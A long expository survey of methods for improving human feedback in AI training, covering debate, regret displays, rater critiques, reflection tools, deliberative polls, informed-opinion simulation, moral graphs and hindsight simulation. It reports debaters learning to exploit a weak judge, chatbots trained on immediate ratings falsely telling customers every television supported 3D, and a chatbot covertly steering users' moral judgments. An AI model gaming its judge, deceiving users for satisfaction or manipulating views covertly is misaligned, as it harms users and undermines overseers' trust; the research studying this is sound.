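Carro and colleagues didn't train their debaters to win. In their review of other work, they describe an experiment in which debaters trained against a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. Wen and colleagues found the same problem, which debate is meant to solve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more relevant to training because it tests whether debate gives a weaker judge better labels for rewarding a stronger model. According to its title, it does, but the work is mainly about producing labels and only secondarily about helping people.

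### Showing people calculated consequences

A designer who can calculate what an action leads to can show raters a number instead of an argument. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, working with Peter Stone's group at the University of Texas at Austin, tried this with a simple game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026). A delivery vehicle on a grid loses a point for every move, gains a point for every coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Participants learned these rules by playing, then compared pairs of short clips of the vehicle moving.

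They could judge a clip by its partial return, which is the number of points the vehicle scores during it. Or they could judge it by its regret, which is how many points the vehicle's choices cost it compared with the best possible play:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $V^*(s_t)$ is the highest score the vehicle can still get from its situation at step $t$, and $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the highest score it can get if it takes action $a_t$ there. If the rater imagines a system that plays perfectly, this is the advantage from Dandekar and colleagues' model with the sign reversed.

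Suppose a vehicle starts five moves from the goal. In clip 1, it makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins. In clip 2, it makes three moves towards the goal. Clip 1 has the higher partial return, −1 compared with −3. But the vehicle in clip 2 can still finish with 45 points, the maximum, so its regret is 0. The vehicle in clip 1 is now eight moves away and can finish with at most 41, so its regret is 4.

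Reward learning requires an assumption about the standard raters use. If a method assumes partial return but raters judge by regret, it will interpret their choices incorrectly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore tried to move raters towards each standard, and compared these raters with people who simply chose the path they preferred.

| What the researchers did | People per group | Moved judgments towards partial return? | Moved judgments towards regret? |
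|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the calculated number with each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught them in one game and tested them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

The researchers changed the question to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage partial return and to "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage regret. They think learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. There was also less room for change, since people with no training already judged more by regret than by partial return.

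In another version, tunnels sent the vehicle to random places. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping people would consider both the points in a clip and how promising the final position was. The only significant shift this question produced was towards regret, which wasn't the aim. Designers who reword a question therefore need to measure the effect.

Reward functions learned from the influenced judgments mostly led to better play than those learned from the comparison group's judgments. The exception was teaching people to calculate partial return, which led to worse play.

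These results show that a designer can move raters towards a chosen standard. They don't show that the raters came to understand their own preferences better, because the researchers supplied the scoring rule. A designer can display regret only if she already knows what every outcome is worth, and nobody knows that for ordinary chatbot answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also note that the standards hardly differ when raters judge single replies, so their methods should matter most for AI systems that carry out long tasks.

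The wording of the question could still affect how a rater judges an answer after seeing how it turned out. For example, a traveller who trusted answer A and got through by luck might rate it lower if asked which answer showed better judgment.

### Reasons that raters write

Written reasons matter most for generative reward models, which write a critique of two answers before naming the better one. Developers usually train these models by rewarding them for matching the rater's choice. With only two answers, a model will often pick the same one as the rater for bad reasons, and training then rewards those reasons too.

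Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used human critiques to correct this. They combined 12,000 comparisons for which people had written critiques with 48,000 that had only a winner. An AI model turned each human critique into a list of key points. A second model learned to write such lists for new comparisons, including those without a human critique. A third checked whether the reward model's own critique matched, omitted or misstated each point. If it matches $m$ points, omits $u$ and misstates $e$, the critique scores

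$$F = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}.$$

Suppose a rater chose the true passport answer, B, and her critique makes four points: the six-month rule, A's false confidence, the advice to ask the consulate, and B's fussy wording. A reward model that matches two, omits one and misstates one scores $4/(4+1+2)$, or about 0.57. This score is added to its reward for choosing B.

A reward model gets no bonus for a critique, however good, if it picks a different response from the rater. If the rater had picked A, a critique that cited the six-month rule and chose B would get no bonus. So in this method, raters' reasons can refine what the reward model learns from a vote, but they can't change which response the vote favors.

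Li and colleagues compared several training methods, starting from two language models. The table gives the average percentage score over seven tests of reward models.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Winners only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Bonus for reasons consistent with the human critique | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| Bonus for similarity to the human critique | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

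The simpler ways of using critiques scored almost the same as training on winners alone, and sometimes worse. The comparison slightly disadvantages the consistency bonus, which can use only the 12,000 comparisons with critiques. EnGRICH gained about three points. It also improved as the researchers increased the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000 while keeping all the winners the same, which is good evidence that the critiques themselves contributed. A chatbot trained with the resulting reward model followed instructions better than one trained with the winners-only version (87.1% against 83.7% on one test). But most of the reward-model tests measure how well a model predicts which answer people preferred, and those people may not have checked any facts.

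*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies the reward for naming the right winner by a measure of how well the model's reasons match people's, so a correct choice receives little reward if the reasons match poorly. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) includes raters' safety justifications in the label, which normally records only a preference for one clip or indifference, so the reasons change what the reward model receives.

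*Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) reports that adding reasons improves training even when a small AI model, rather than a rater, writes them. Some of the benefit of written reasons may therefore come from giving the model being trained more text to learn from, not from anything particular to the rater.

A rater's reasons can also fail to match her own judgment. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), an AI read four reviewers' critiques from a machine-learning conference and inferred ratings of 6, 8, 6 and 8. The reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. This is a tiny sample, but a developer who trains on both reasons and votes should expect some reasons to conflict with the votes.

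### Telling information from persuasion

To test whether reading an explanation has informed raters, a designer needs questions with known answers that the raters can't see, and some explanations that argue for a wrong answer. If every explanation is correct, raters who understand the explanations and raters who merely defer to them will give the same answers.

The studies by Wen, Jain, Recchia, Carro and their colleagues all meet both conditions. Recchia's participants were more confident after 20 minutes of research, so they would have looked better informed if the study had had no answer key. Jain and colleagues could recommend quoted evidence over verdicts only because they could check separately what happened when the AI was wrong.

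The answer keys also come from people. Groups of three to five readers with no time limit decided the correct answers for Wen and colleagues' reading task, and subject experts verified the answers in Recchia and colleagues' second study. This is acceptable for factual questions because anyone who doubts an answer can look it up or test it.

There is no such answer key for how much hedging a traveller should have to put up with. Jain and colleagues argue that when the question is what people prefer, people are more accurate than AI systems by definition. On that view, a rater who changes her mind after reading a critique was right both before and after, so her accuracy can't show whether the critique taught her something or merely persuaded her.

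In the peer-review study, four people who read the same AI-written critique gave ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have drawn their attention to the same real strengths and weaknesses, or it may have given them a common starting point. Four people are far too few to settle this. A larger sample would only show that the critique narrows the range, not which ratings were better, because the paper has no true score.

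For such questions, a designer can still check the factual claims in an explanation separately and give different raters opposing critiques, much like the varied briefings that answer Velleman's objection. But a critique can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. One that mentions the hour on the phone to the consulate but leaves out the missed flight is accurate, and will turn raters against B. Raters can't object to an omission they don't know about. Only the rater can say whether she still accepts her new judgment after thinking it over.

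## Experiments that ask people to reflect or deliberate

Researchers can easily find out whether a judgment changes when people reflect on it. They learn more by checking whether people give the new judgment again later or under pressure. To find out whether the judgment has improved, they need a standard other than the judgment itself, such as a fact, a rule the person had already accepted, or the person's satisfaction with the choice some weeks later.

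### Questions that help a person state her standard

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a separate reward model for each person from a conversation with them. In their first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo judged whether a computer-controlled agent behaved respectfully as it picked apples on a small grid where four agents each owned an orchard.

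The conversation began with a few clips of the agent that the system had picked to be as varied as possible. The participant said whether each was respectful and why. GPT-3.5 then guessed which features she was relying on, suggested others, and asked whether they mattered to her. If this changed her idea of respect, she went through the clips again. After that, the model predicted her verdicts on new clips and asked her about the one it was least sure of. It measured its uncertainty as

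$$U = 1 - |p_1 - p_0|,$$

where $p_1$ is the probability it gave to "respectful" and $p_0$ the probability it gave to "disrespectful". A clip at 55% and 45% has an uncertainty of 0.9, and a clip at 95% and 5% has 0.1, so the model would ask about the first.

GPT-3.5 then used the whole conversation to predict how she would judge further clips. Blair and colleagues compared this method with a version that had each person's explained examples but not the discussion of features, and with small neural networks trained on 30 labels per person. In a second study, nine people went through the same process with dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should endanger. The table gives the share of each person's labels that each method predicted correctly. For the first study, the figures average the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful clips, so guessing scores 50%.

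| Method | Respectful agent (21 people) | Self-driving car (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 without the discussion | 59% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 with the discussion | 68% | 65% |
| Network trained on one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The discussion improved GPT-3.5's predictions in both studies, though the second result is borderline (p = .05) and comes from only nine people. With the discussion, GPT-3.5 outperformed the trained networks only in the first study, where participants had such different ideas of respect that the network trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing. Participants in the second study agreed more about the driving dilemmas, and the trained networks easily outperformed GPT-3.5, although they needed 30 labels per person while GPT-3.5 used six examples.

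These results show that the discussion gave the model a better account of what each person thought afterwards, but not that it improved anyone's views. They also don't show how much those views changed, because participants labelled the clips only after the conversation. Several said in interviews that the system's suggestions had altered their idea of respect. Any suggestion a participant adopted appeared in both the conversation the model read and the labels it had to predict, so the system may have scored well partly by influencing the answers. Blair and colleagues could have checked this by asking people to label some clips beforehand. Seven of the 21 participants in the first study and one of the nine in the second went back to the start because their idea had changed, so for most people the conversation seems to have helped them express a view more than it changed their mind.

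### Marking lines of reasoning instead of answers

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, showed people the decisions that lead to an answer. Their system uses language models to turn an open question into a tree of choices, where each path ends in a different answer. For a request to a chatbot, the early choices are about what the user intends and whether helping would cause problems, and the later ones are about whether to refuse, explain or find a way round the problem.

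Five computer science graduate students used it to judge how a chatbot should respond to a request that people disagree about. Each first ranked four ready-made answers, which took about ten minutes, and wrote down an ideal answer and the considerations behind it. They then spent about 35 minutes marking paths through the tree as ideal, acceptable or unacceptable, and said whether their ideal answer had changed.

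Two of the five participants changed their ideal answer. One had wanted the chatbot to respond to a question about skin-whitening products in Asia by first warning about harmful beauty standards, but now preferred that it give the history and market context and ask what the user wanted to explore. Another had wanted the chatbot to respond to a question about whether homosexuality is a sin by asking which religious tradition the user meant, and added a neutral overview as a second ideal answer. The other three kept their answers and added to them.

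One of those three had refused to polish an essay that called European colonization a blessing for indigenous people. While marking paths, this participant considered making an exception for class exercises, then decided that people would learn to use it as a workaround and went back to refusing. The participant's ideal answer didn't change, but they had tested it against a serious objection and now had another reason for it, which is some evidence that their view was settling. After reflection, confidence rose for three participants and fell for two, one of whom explained that greater clarity had made them less confident.

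The comparison can't separate the effect of the tree from that of extra time. Everyone ranked answers first, then spent more than three times as long on the tree, so another half hour with just the four answers might have led to some of the same revisions. The tree also supplies the options people consider. In a similar test by Ye and colleagues, one of five people writing philosophy essays worried about surrendering their own inquiry to the structure they had been given. That participant preferred the single line of thought in an ordinary chat but ultimately judged the tree very helpful.

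Marking paths can record the assumption that makes an answer bad, which votes leave out. One participant traced a whole set of bad answers to a single flawed assumption near the top of the tree, and asked whether they could reject everything below it at once. On the passport question, a rater could reject the assumption that any unexpired passport will do, and with it every answer that depends on that assumption, including ones she never read. The same participant said that ranking had led them to ask which answer they would prefer, while the tree had led them to imagine other people's situations. This fits Goodin's view that people express different preferences in different settings.

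### What people would like to want

Reflection takes time, and a designer might get part of its benefit by asking a different question. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would ideally want to. These "ideal preferences" are what people say they would like to want. They aren't idealized preferences, because people stated them without extra information or time.

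The researchers trained models to predict both kinds of rating for ten of the articles from a person's interest in the other 42. They then recruited 6,488 new participants, who rated the 42 articles and received a recommendation from the remaining ten. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to get the article she was predicted to want most, the one she was predicted to ideally want most, or a random one. Both kinds of tailored recommendation did better than random ones on every measure.

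The main comparison used the 2,504 participants for whom the two models would have recommended different articles. The researchers asked each participant whether they wanted to read the recommended article, then had everyone read it so that the later ratings would not come only from people who had chosen it. All ratings below use a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Fitted to actual preferences | Fitted to ideal preferences |
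|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The researchers preregistered eleven predictions, and ten were correct. The pattern fits Kleinberg and colleagues' two-selves model, in which clicks are a poor guide to what a user's deliberate self wants.

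Participants enjoyed the ideal-preference recommendations less but rated themselves clearly better off with them. They made that judgment minutes after reading, though, and someone who has read personal finance tips instead of a story about a paternity scandal may say she is better off because she thinks she should be. The researchers didn't find out whether anyone's finances improved, and nobody paid for the service.

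People would also have given up little with the ideal-preference model. When the researchers simulated its choices on the first group, people actually wanted its recommendations only about 4 points less on a 100-point scale than the other model's (52 against 57), but ideally wanted them about 15 points more (65 against 50). A flattering answer may attract a chatbot user more strongly than a celebrity story attracts a reader, in which case the loss of enjoyment could be larger.

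In AI training, a designer could ask raters which answer they like and then which they would like to prefer. The second question is attractive because it adds only seconds to each comparison, while a briefing or a delay adds minutes or days. A rater who enjoys flattery but wishes she didn't could say so. But the extra question, like reflection, gives raters no new facts, so it wouldn't help a rater who believes the flat yes about the passport.

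### When thinking it over helps and when it does harm

In "When Choices Are Mistakes" (2022), the economists Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck first asked participants which rules they wanted their choices to follow, and gave them a financial reason to answer seriously. One rule was transitivity, under which someone who prefers lottery 1 to lottery 2, and lottery 2 to lottery 3, should prefer lottery 1 to lottery 3. Participants then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had accepted, the researchers showed them the conflict and let them change the choices, drop the rule or leave the conflict as it was.

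In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, many participants had wanted to follow rules such as transitivity, and many revised their choices to fit them. This is better evidence of improvement than a change of mind alone, because participants had endorsed the rules before they knew they would break them. But the improvement is only in consistency, since someone can satisfy transitivity with three choices that she will regret. People may also revise because an experimenter has pointed out a problem. Nielsen and Rehbeck guarded against one form of this by also offering rules that contradicted the usual ones, to see whether participants would accept any rule they were offered.

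A designer could do the same with raters. Suppose a rater accepts the rule that a chatbot shouldn't sound certain about something that could strand a traveller, and then votes for answer A, which breaks the rule. The designer can show her the rule and the vote together. If she changes the vote, she has approved the correction. If she drops the rule, the designer has learned that it mattered less to her than it seemed.

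Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler found that reflection can also make judgments worse. In "Thinking Too Much" (1991), students tasted five strawberry jams that experts had ranked for *Consumer Reports*. Half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before giving their ratings. Their ratings hardly agreed with the experts' rankings (an average correlation of about .11), while the other students' ratings agreed fairly well (about .55). In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons for choosing university courses were less likely to choose the courses that earlier students had rated highly.

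Wilson and Schooler propose that people list the reasons easiest to put into words, which may not be the ones behind their original preference, and then adjust their preference to match the list. A student may like a jam for a texture she can't describe, write about its sweetness instead, and end up rating the jam on its sweetness.

A later experiment by Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) used people's own satisfaction as the standard, which largely answers the objection that students need not like what experts like. Participants chose a poster to take home, and some analysed their reasons first. Those who did chose different kinds of poster from the others, and about three weeks later they reported being less happy with their choice.

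The experiments had opposite results, but they tested different kinds of judgment. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants compared their choices with a rule that can be stated exactly, whereas much of what makes a jam or a poster pleasant is hard to state. If this explains the difference, asking raters to think again should help most when an answer conflicts with a fact or principle they accept, and could make their judgments worse when they choose between two poems. Neither team tested that explanation directly, but it is some reason for caution about Blair and colleagues' system, which asks people to name the features they are using. One of their participants reported deciding several of the driving dilemmas by "vibes", and a model that needs stated features can miss such judgments or lead the person to replace them.

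A conversation can also steer people while seeming only to help them think. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), participants rated how wrong an action was on a scale from 1 to 9 and then talked to a chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbot to act as an empathetic ethics coach with a neutral position, but also to raise ratings that started below 5 and lower those that started above 5. It was told to do this through questions and comparisons, without revealing the direction. According to the title, the changes lasted.

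For the same action, this chatbot would make a lenient person harsher and a harsh person more lenient. The direction depended on the person's starting point, not the merits of the case, yet both people could feel that they had thought harder about it. So neither a lasting change nor a feeling of having reflected shows that a judgment improved. As with the BITE ratings, the limits of the scale could also produce some movement towards the middle, so the relevant comparison is with people who talked about something else.

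### Deliberative polls on AI

Groups can raise objections that no single person would think of. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think if it had a good opportunity to consider an issue. Organisers survey a random sample, send the participants balanced briefing materials, and bring them together in small moderated groups. The groups agree on questions to put to experts who hold competing views. At the end, the participants answer the survey again.

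Meta, working with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, used this method for its Community Forum on generative AI in October 2023. About 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met online in small groups to discuss how chatbots should behave. Opinion shifted on several questions between the surveys taken before and after the discussions. Afterward, majorities in each country accepted that a chatbot could use a person's past conversations to improve its answers, and that it could behave in a humanlike way, as long as users knew about it. Meta later held another forum, on AI agents.

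Discussion is well suited to producing conditions like the one about telling users. A rater comparing two chatbot replies can pick the warmer one, but she can't record that she accepts warmth only if the user knows a machine is producing it. However, a developer can't train a reward model directly on the forum's conclusion. Someone first has to turn a principle about disclosure into judgments of particular answers, and the participants aren't there to say whether those judgments are what they meant.

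Comparing the two surveys shows the net change in opinion, which can hide how many people changed their minds. If support for a proposal rises from 60 to 62 people out of 100, two opponents may have become supporters, or 22 may have done so while 20 supporters became opponents. The organisers can tell these apart only by following each person's answers. To find out how much people would have changed anyway, they also need a control group that answers both surveys without the discussion, and Fishkin's team often recruits one.

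Even with a control group, the before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of the briefing, the experts and the other participants, so it can't show whether people learned something or went along with their group. Asking factual questions in both surveys helps. If the people whose knowledge rose most also changed their opinions most, learning is a more likely explanation, though an eager participant might do both for other reasons. A survey straight after the event also can't show whether the new opinions last. To find that out, the organisers have to contact people again months later.

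It also matters who writes the briefing and chooses the experts, which is part of the wider objection about designers' values. Scale is the greater practical limit on using deliberation as a source of training data, because a weekend of discussion may produce considered opinions on a few dozen proposals, while a reward model learns from many thousands of comparisons.

### Estimating what an informed public would say

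Two American political scientists, Larry Bartels and Scott Althaus, avoided the cost of deliberation by estimating informed opinion from ordinary surveys. The method has four steps:

1. Ask a sample of people for their opinions, their circumstances (such as age, sex, income and education) and enough factual questions to measure what they know. Bartels used interviewers' ratings of how well informed each person seemed, while Althaus relied on factual questions.
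2. Fit a statistical model that predicts a person's opinion from her circumstances and her knowledge, and let knowledge affect people in different circumstances differently.
3. Keep each person's circumstances as they are, set her knowledge to the highest level, and have the model predict her opinion again.
4. Average these predictions and compare the result with what people actually said.

With one circumstance $x$ and knowledge $k$ running from 0 to 1, a simple version of the model is

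$$P(\text{yes} \mid x,k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha + \beta x + \gamma k + \delta x k)}},$$

which uses the same curve as Bradley-Terry fitting. The term $\delta x k$ allows knowledge to push people in different circumstances in different directions. The simulated informed opinion is the average of $P(\text{yes} \mid x, 1)$ over everyone in the sample.

In "Uninformed Votes" (1996), Bartels applied the method to American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He estimated that individual voters' chances of supporting a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from what they would have been with full information. Much of this cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. In 1998, Althaus extended the method to policy opinions and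 found that collective preferences shifted there too. These results contradict the view that ignorance only adds random noise, which a large enough sample would remove.

Of the 100 raters of the passport answers, 27 picked answer B, the true one. Suppose the designer also gives all 100 a short quiz on entry rules and asks how often they travel.

| Raters | Number | Picked B |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent travellers who know the rule | 16 | 14 |
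| Frequent travellers who don't | 24 | 2 |
| Occasional travellers who know the rule | 4 | 2 |
| Occasional travellers who don't | 56 | 9 |

Of the 20 raters who know the rule, 16 (80%) picked B. But frequent travellers are overrepresented among those 20, so the method estimates the vote separately for each group. It applies the share of informed frequent travellers who picked B to all 40 frequent travellers, which gives $40 \times 14/16 = 35$ votes, and does the same for the 60 occasional travellers, which gives $60 \times 2/4 = 30$. Together, these give a simulated vote of 65% for B.

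That is well above 27%, but the figure for the 60 occasional travellers depends on four people. If one of the four had voted differently, the estimate would have been 50% or 80%. The fewer informed members a group has, the more the method has to extrapolate from them.

A larger sample would fix that, but the method would still assume that uninformed people would think like informed people in similar circumstances if they learned the same facts. The two groups may differ in other ways. An occasional traveller may know the six-month rule because an airline once turned her away, and that experience, as well as the rule, could make her cautious. The survey records her as informed, so the model's estimate of the effect of knowledge includes any effect of the experience. A designer could test the assumption by showing the rule to a random selection of uninformed raters and checking whether their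 votes match the model's prediction.

The Bartels and Althaus simulations estimate informed preferences that no one has expressed. Nobody in them changes their mind, so they can't show whether people's preferences would change or settle, and the people they describe can't confirm or reject the estimates unless someone asks them. The method's advantage for AI training is that it fits existing practice. A developer could give the reward model each rater's quiz score as an extra input, then train the chatbot on the scores it predicts a fully informed rater would give. Raters' knowledge would then no longer be part of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context.

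### Judging which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, asked people to judge whether a change in someone's values was an improvement, whereas the methods so far ask what people think or estimate what they would think. They called the result a moral graph and intended it to replace votes on answers when training a model.

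The researchers recruited 500 people who represented the US population by age, sex and politics. Each participant picked a difficult request to a chatbot, for example from a Christian girl considering an abortion or a parent whose son won't do his homework, and told GPT-4 what the chatbot should take into account. Many began with a slogan or a rule. GPT-4 then asked about choices they had made themselves, or about people they admired, until they could say what they paid attention to when choosing. One participant might begin with obedience to scripture and end up with helping the girl find people in her life with more experience. The system wrote the result on a "values card", which the participant could edit. Of all participants, 97% ended up with a card.

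This step already screens what participants say. Klingefjord and colleagues keep only criteria that a person sees as part of living well, not those that are merely useful for some other end. The step also excludes preferences that come only from ideology, as *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) explains. In Goodin's terms this is an input filter, though the participant helps to apply it and approves the card.

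To link the cards, GPT-4 wrote short stories about a person who moves from one value to another. Each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser. If most participants said yes, the graph gained an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one. Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, because the new value clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it with something else that matters. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The median participant took 15 minutes.

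They ranked the values with PageRank, the method that Google developed for ranking web pages. Each value passes most of its score along its arrows, so a link from a high-scoring value is worth more than one from a low-scoring value. Take four values for answering the traveller:

- "Reassure her" and "keep it short" both have arrows to "claim only what you can support".
- "Claim only what you can support" has an arrow to "help her act in time".

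"Claim only what you can support" receives two arrows and "help her act in time" receives one. With PageRank's usual setting, however, "help her act in time" scores higher, 0.41 to 0.34, because it inherits the support for the value before it. The other two values score 0.125 each. Klingefjord and colleagues wanted this effect because it can raise the rank of a value that few people think of but many recognise as an advance. The effect also makes the winner depend heavily on a few arrows, and so on which pairs of values GPT-4 wrote stories about.

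As evidence that the method finds expertise, the researchers looked at participants who had had or considered an abortion. The most common value among these participants, "informed autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more people's judgments came in, but fell slightly when the researchers counted direct votes. This evidence covers only one value on one topic. The researchers also found that participants were as likely to select values that came from a different request (38.3%) as values from their own (38.2%), and took this as a sign that the values generalize. But the system chose which values to show partly by their similarity to the participant's own, so people may have been picking values that resembled theirs.

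About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair place between one that others judged wiser and one that others judged less wise. *OpenAI x DFT*, an early report on the project by the Meaning Alignment Institute, where the three researchers work, states that 71% found the process clarified their thinking. These figures are good evidence that people accept the procedure. *Full-Stack Alignment* goes further than the original result in reporting that 89% agreed that both the process and the output were fair, since participants judged the place of their own value and not the whole graph.

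Only the judgments of wisdom could show improvement, and they depend on the stories. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the move from one value to the other look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants who agree may be persuaded by the story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by giving half of the participants the same two values with a story that reverses the direction of the change. If people also agreed that the reverse change was a gain, the arrow between the values would be little evidence that one is wiser than the other.

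The participants also judge a fictional person's progress and needn't have lived through the change. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a strength, because people can recognise good moral learning that they haven't done themselves. They contrast their method with coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI has to guess what wiser versions of us would want. In a moral graph, real people approve each step, and anyone who doubts a winning value can trace it back to them.

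Klingefjord and colleagues hadn't yet trained a model on the moral graph. They suggested that annotators, or another AI, could rate answers by how well each answer follows the winning value for the situation. *Full-Stack Alignment* uses the graph as a worked example of how to represent values, and notes that turning winning values into responses is not part of the method. *Research Applications*, from the researchers' own Meaning Alignment Institute, lists a large synthetic moral graph for fine-tuning an open model as funded work in progress.

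The institute has since released *WiseLLama-8B*, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on "an explicit representation of values". Its training data are synthetic conversations about questions of value, so real participants' reflections may have reached the model only indirectly, if at all. In 2024 Klingefjord and colleagues didn't know whether users would prefer a model trained on a moral graph. An experiment could test this by comparing such a model with the same base model trained on ordinary ratings, but users' immediate judgments would be a poor measure of whether its answers were wiser.

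## Training experiments with simulated outcomes

A rater who has read a critique or reflected for half an hour still doesn't know how acting on an answer would turn out. Gebreegziabher and colleagues waited for real events before asking people to rate again, which is slow and yields few ratings. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead used a language model to simulate what happens to someone who acts on a chatbot's advice, and showed the rater the result before the rater chose between answers. They call this method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

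### Rating a forecast and rating an outcome

A traveller who rates answer A on the spot is partly rating a forecast, because she likes the answer for the easy trip she now expects. Liang and colleagues call the benefit she expects the foresight value. The hindsight value is the benefit that a simulator predicts for her. In simplified form,

$$V_{\text{fore}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[EU(s,z)\right], \qquad V_{\text{hind}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^{W}}\left[EU(s,z)\right].$$

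Here $z$ is her state of mind after the conversation, $s$ is the state of the world, and $EU(s,z)$ is how well things go on average if the world is in state $s$ and she acts as someone in state of mind $z$ would. The formulas differ only in whether $s$ comes from her own beliefs $b$, as in foresight value, or from the simulator's beliefs $P^{W}$, as in hindsight value.

Suppose that being turned away at the airport is worth −20 to her, phoning the consulate and renewing her passport −1, and an untroubled trip 0. Airlines actually turn away 40% of travellers with a passport like hers. After reading A, which says yes without qualification, she puts the risk at 2%, so she books and expects a value of −0.4. After reading B, which is true but hedged, she phones, renews and expects −1. A therefore has the higher foresight value. But if the simulator uses the correct 40% rate, A's hindsight value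 is $0.4 \times (-20) = -8$, while B's is still −1.

The chatbot can improve A's foresight value just by sounding surer. If her estimate of the risk falls from 2% to zero, she expects 0 instead of −0.4, although the trip is no safer. Training on her forecasts therefore rewards answers that raise her expectations. The chatbot's wording can't change the simulator's 40% if the simulator doesn't read the conversation, and Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of its prompt. The chatbot can then earn a better hindsight rating only by changing what she does, for example by getting her to renew.

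A simulation has to stop somewhere, and Liang and colleagues prove a lemma about what is lost by stopping early. Let $\Delta U$ be the true difference in benefit between two chatbots, and $\Delta U_N$ the difference over only the first $N$ steps after the conversation. If the benefit at each step lies between $\underline{r}$ and $\bar{r}$, and each later step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, then

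$$\left|\Delta U_N - \Delta U\right| \leq \frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar{r}-\underline{r})}{1-\gamma}.$$

The possible error shrinks exponentially as the simulation gets longer. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and benefits between 0 and 1, it is at most 9 for $N = 0$, 1.1 for $N = 20$ and 0.05 for $N = 50$. To the traveller, A looks excellent if the simulation ends when she books, but not if it continues to the check-in desk. Liang and colleagues also show that, with a long enough simulation, the votes of a rater who follows the Bradley-Terry formula get arbitrarily close to those she would cast with unlimited hindsight. Both results assume that the steps she sees are accurate, so they don't apply to a simulator that gets the airline's behaviour wrong.

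### From advice to rating

The main experiment took place in a simulated online marketplace. Each task offered three products of one type, such as televisions, with eight features each. The chatbot could see all the features, but the customer had to ask about them. Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model from Meta, played the customer, the simulator and the rater. Each comparison went through four steps:

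1. The customer, who needs a particular feature, asks a shop's chatbot for advice.
2. She buys one of the products or leaves.
3. The simulator reports whether the product she bought has the feature.
4. After visiting two shops, she says which gave the better service.

For the standard version, Liang and colleagues left out the third step. They collected 10,000 training comparisons for each type of advice and used them to train two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

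To check whether the advice had served the customer, the researchers scored each decision themselves. A purchase that lacks the required feature scores −1, and leaving without buying scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, a buyer who pays 500 dollars when the cheapest suitable product costs 400 dollars scores 0.8.

In one task, the customer needed a television that could play 3D films. Two of the three sets could, at $1,807 and $1,475, and the listing for the third, at $953, had no information about 3D. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that all three could, and the customer bought the cheapest. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings explained that the third listing lacked this information and recommended the $1,475 set, which scores 1.

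### Satisfaction and benefit during training

Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with PPO, which uses a reward model as described at the start, and with DPO, which trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. The table gives the customers' average satisfaction, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and their average utility.

| Training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
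| PPO, hindsight ratings | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight ratings | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Customers of chatbots trained on immediate ratings were almost perfectly satisfied, but their average utility was −0.71, which is possible only if at least 71% of them bought something that lacked the feature they needed. As training went on, their satisfaction rose while their utility fell. Hindsight training raised utility, and the same pattern appeared when the chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses.

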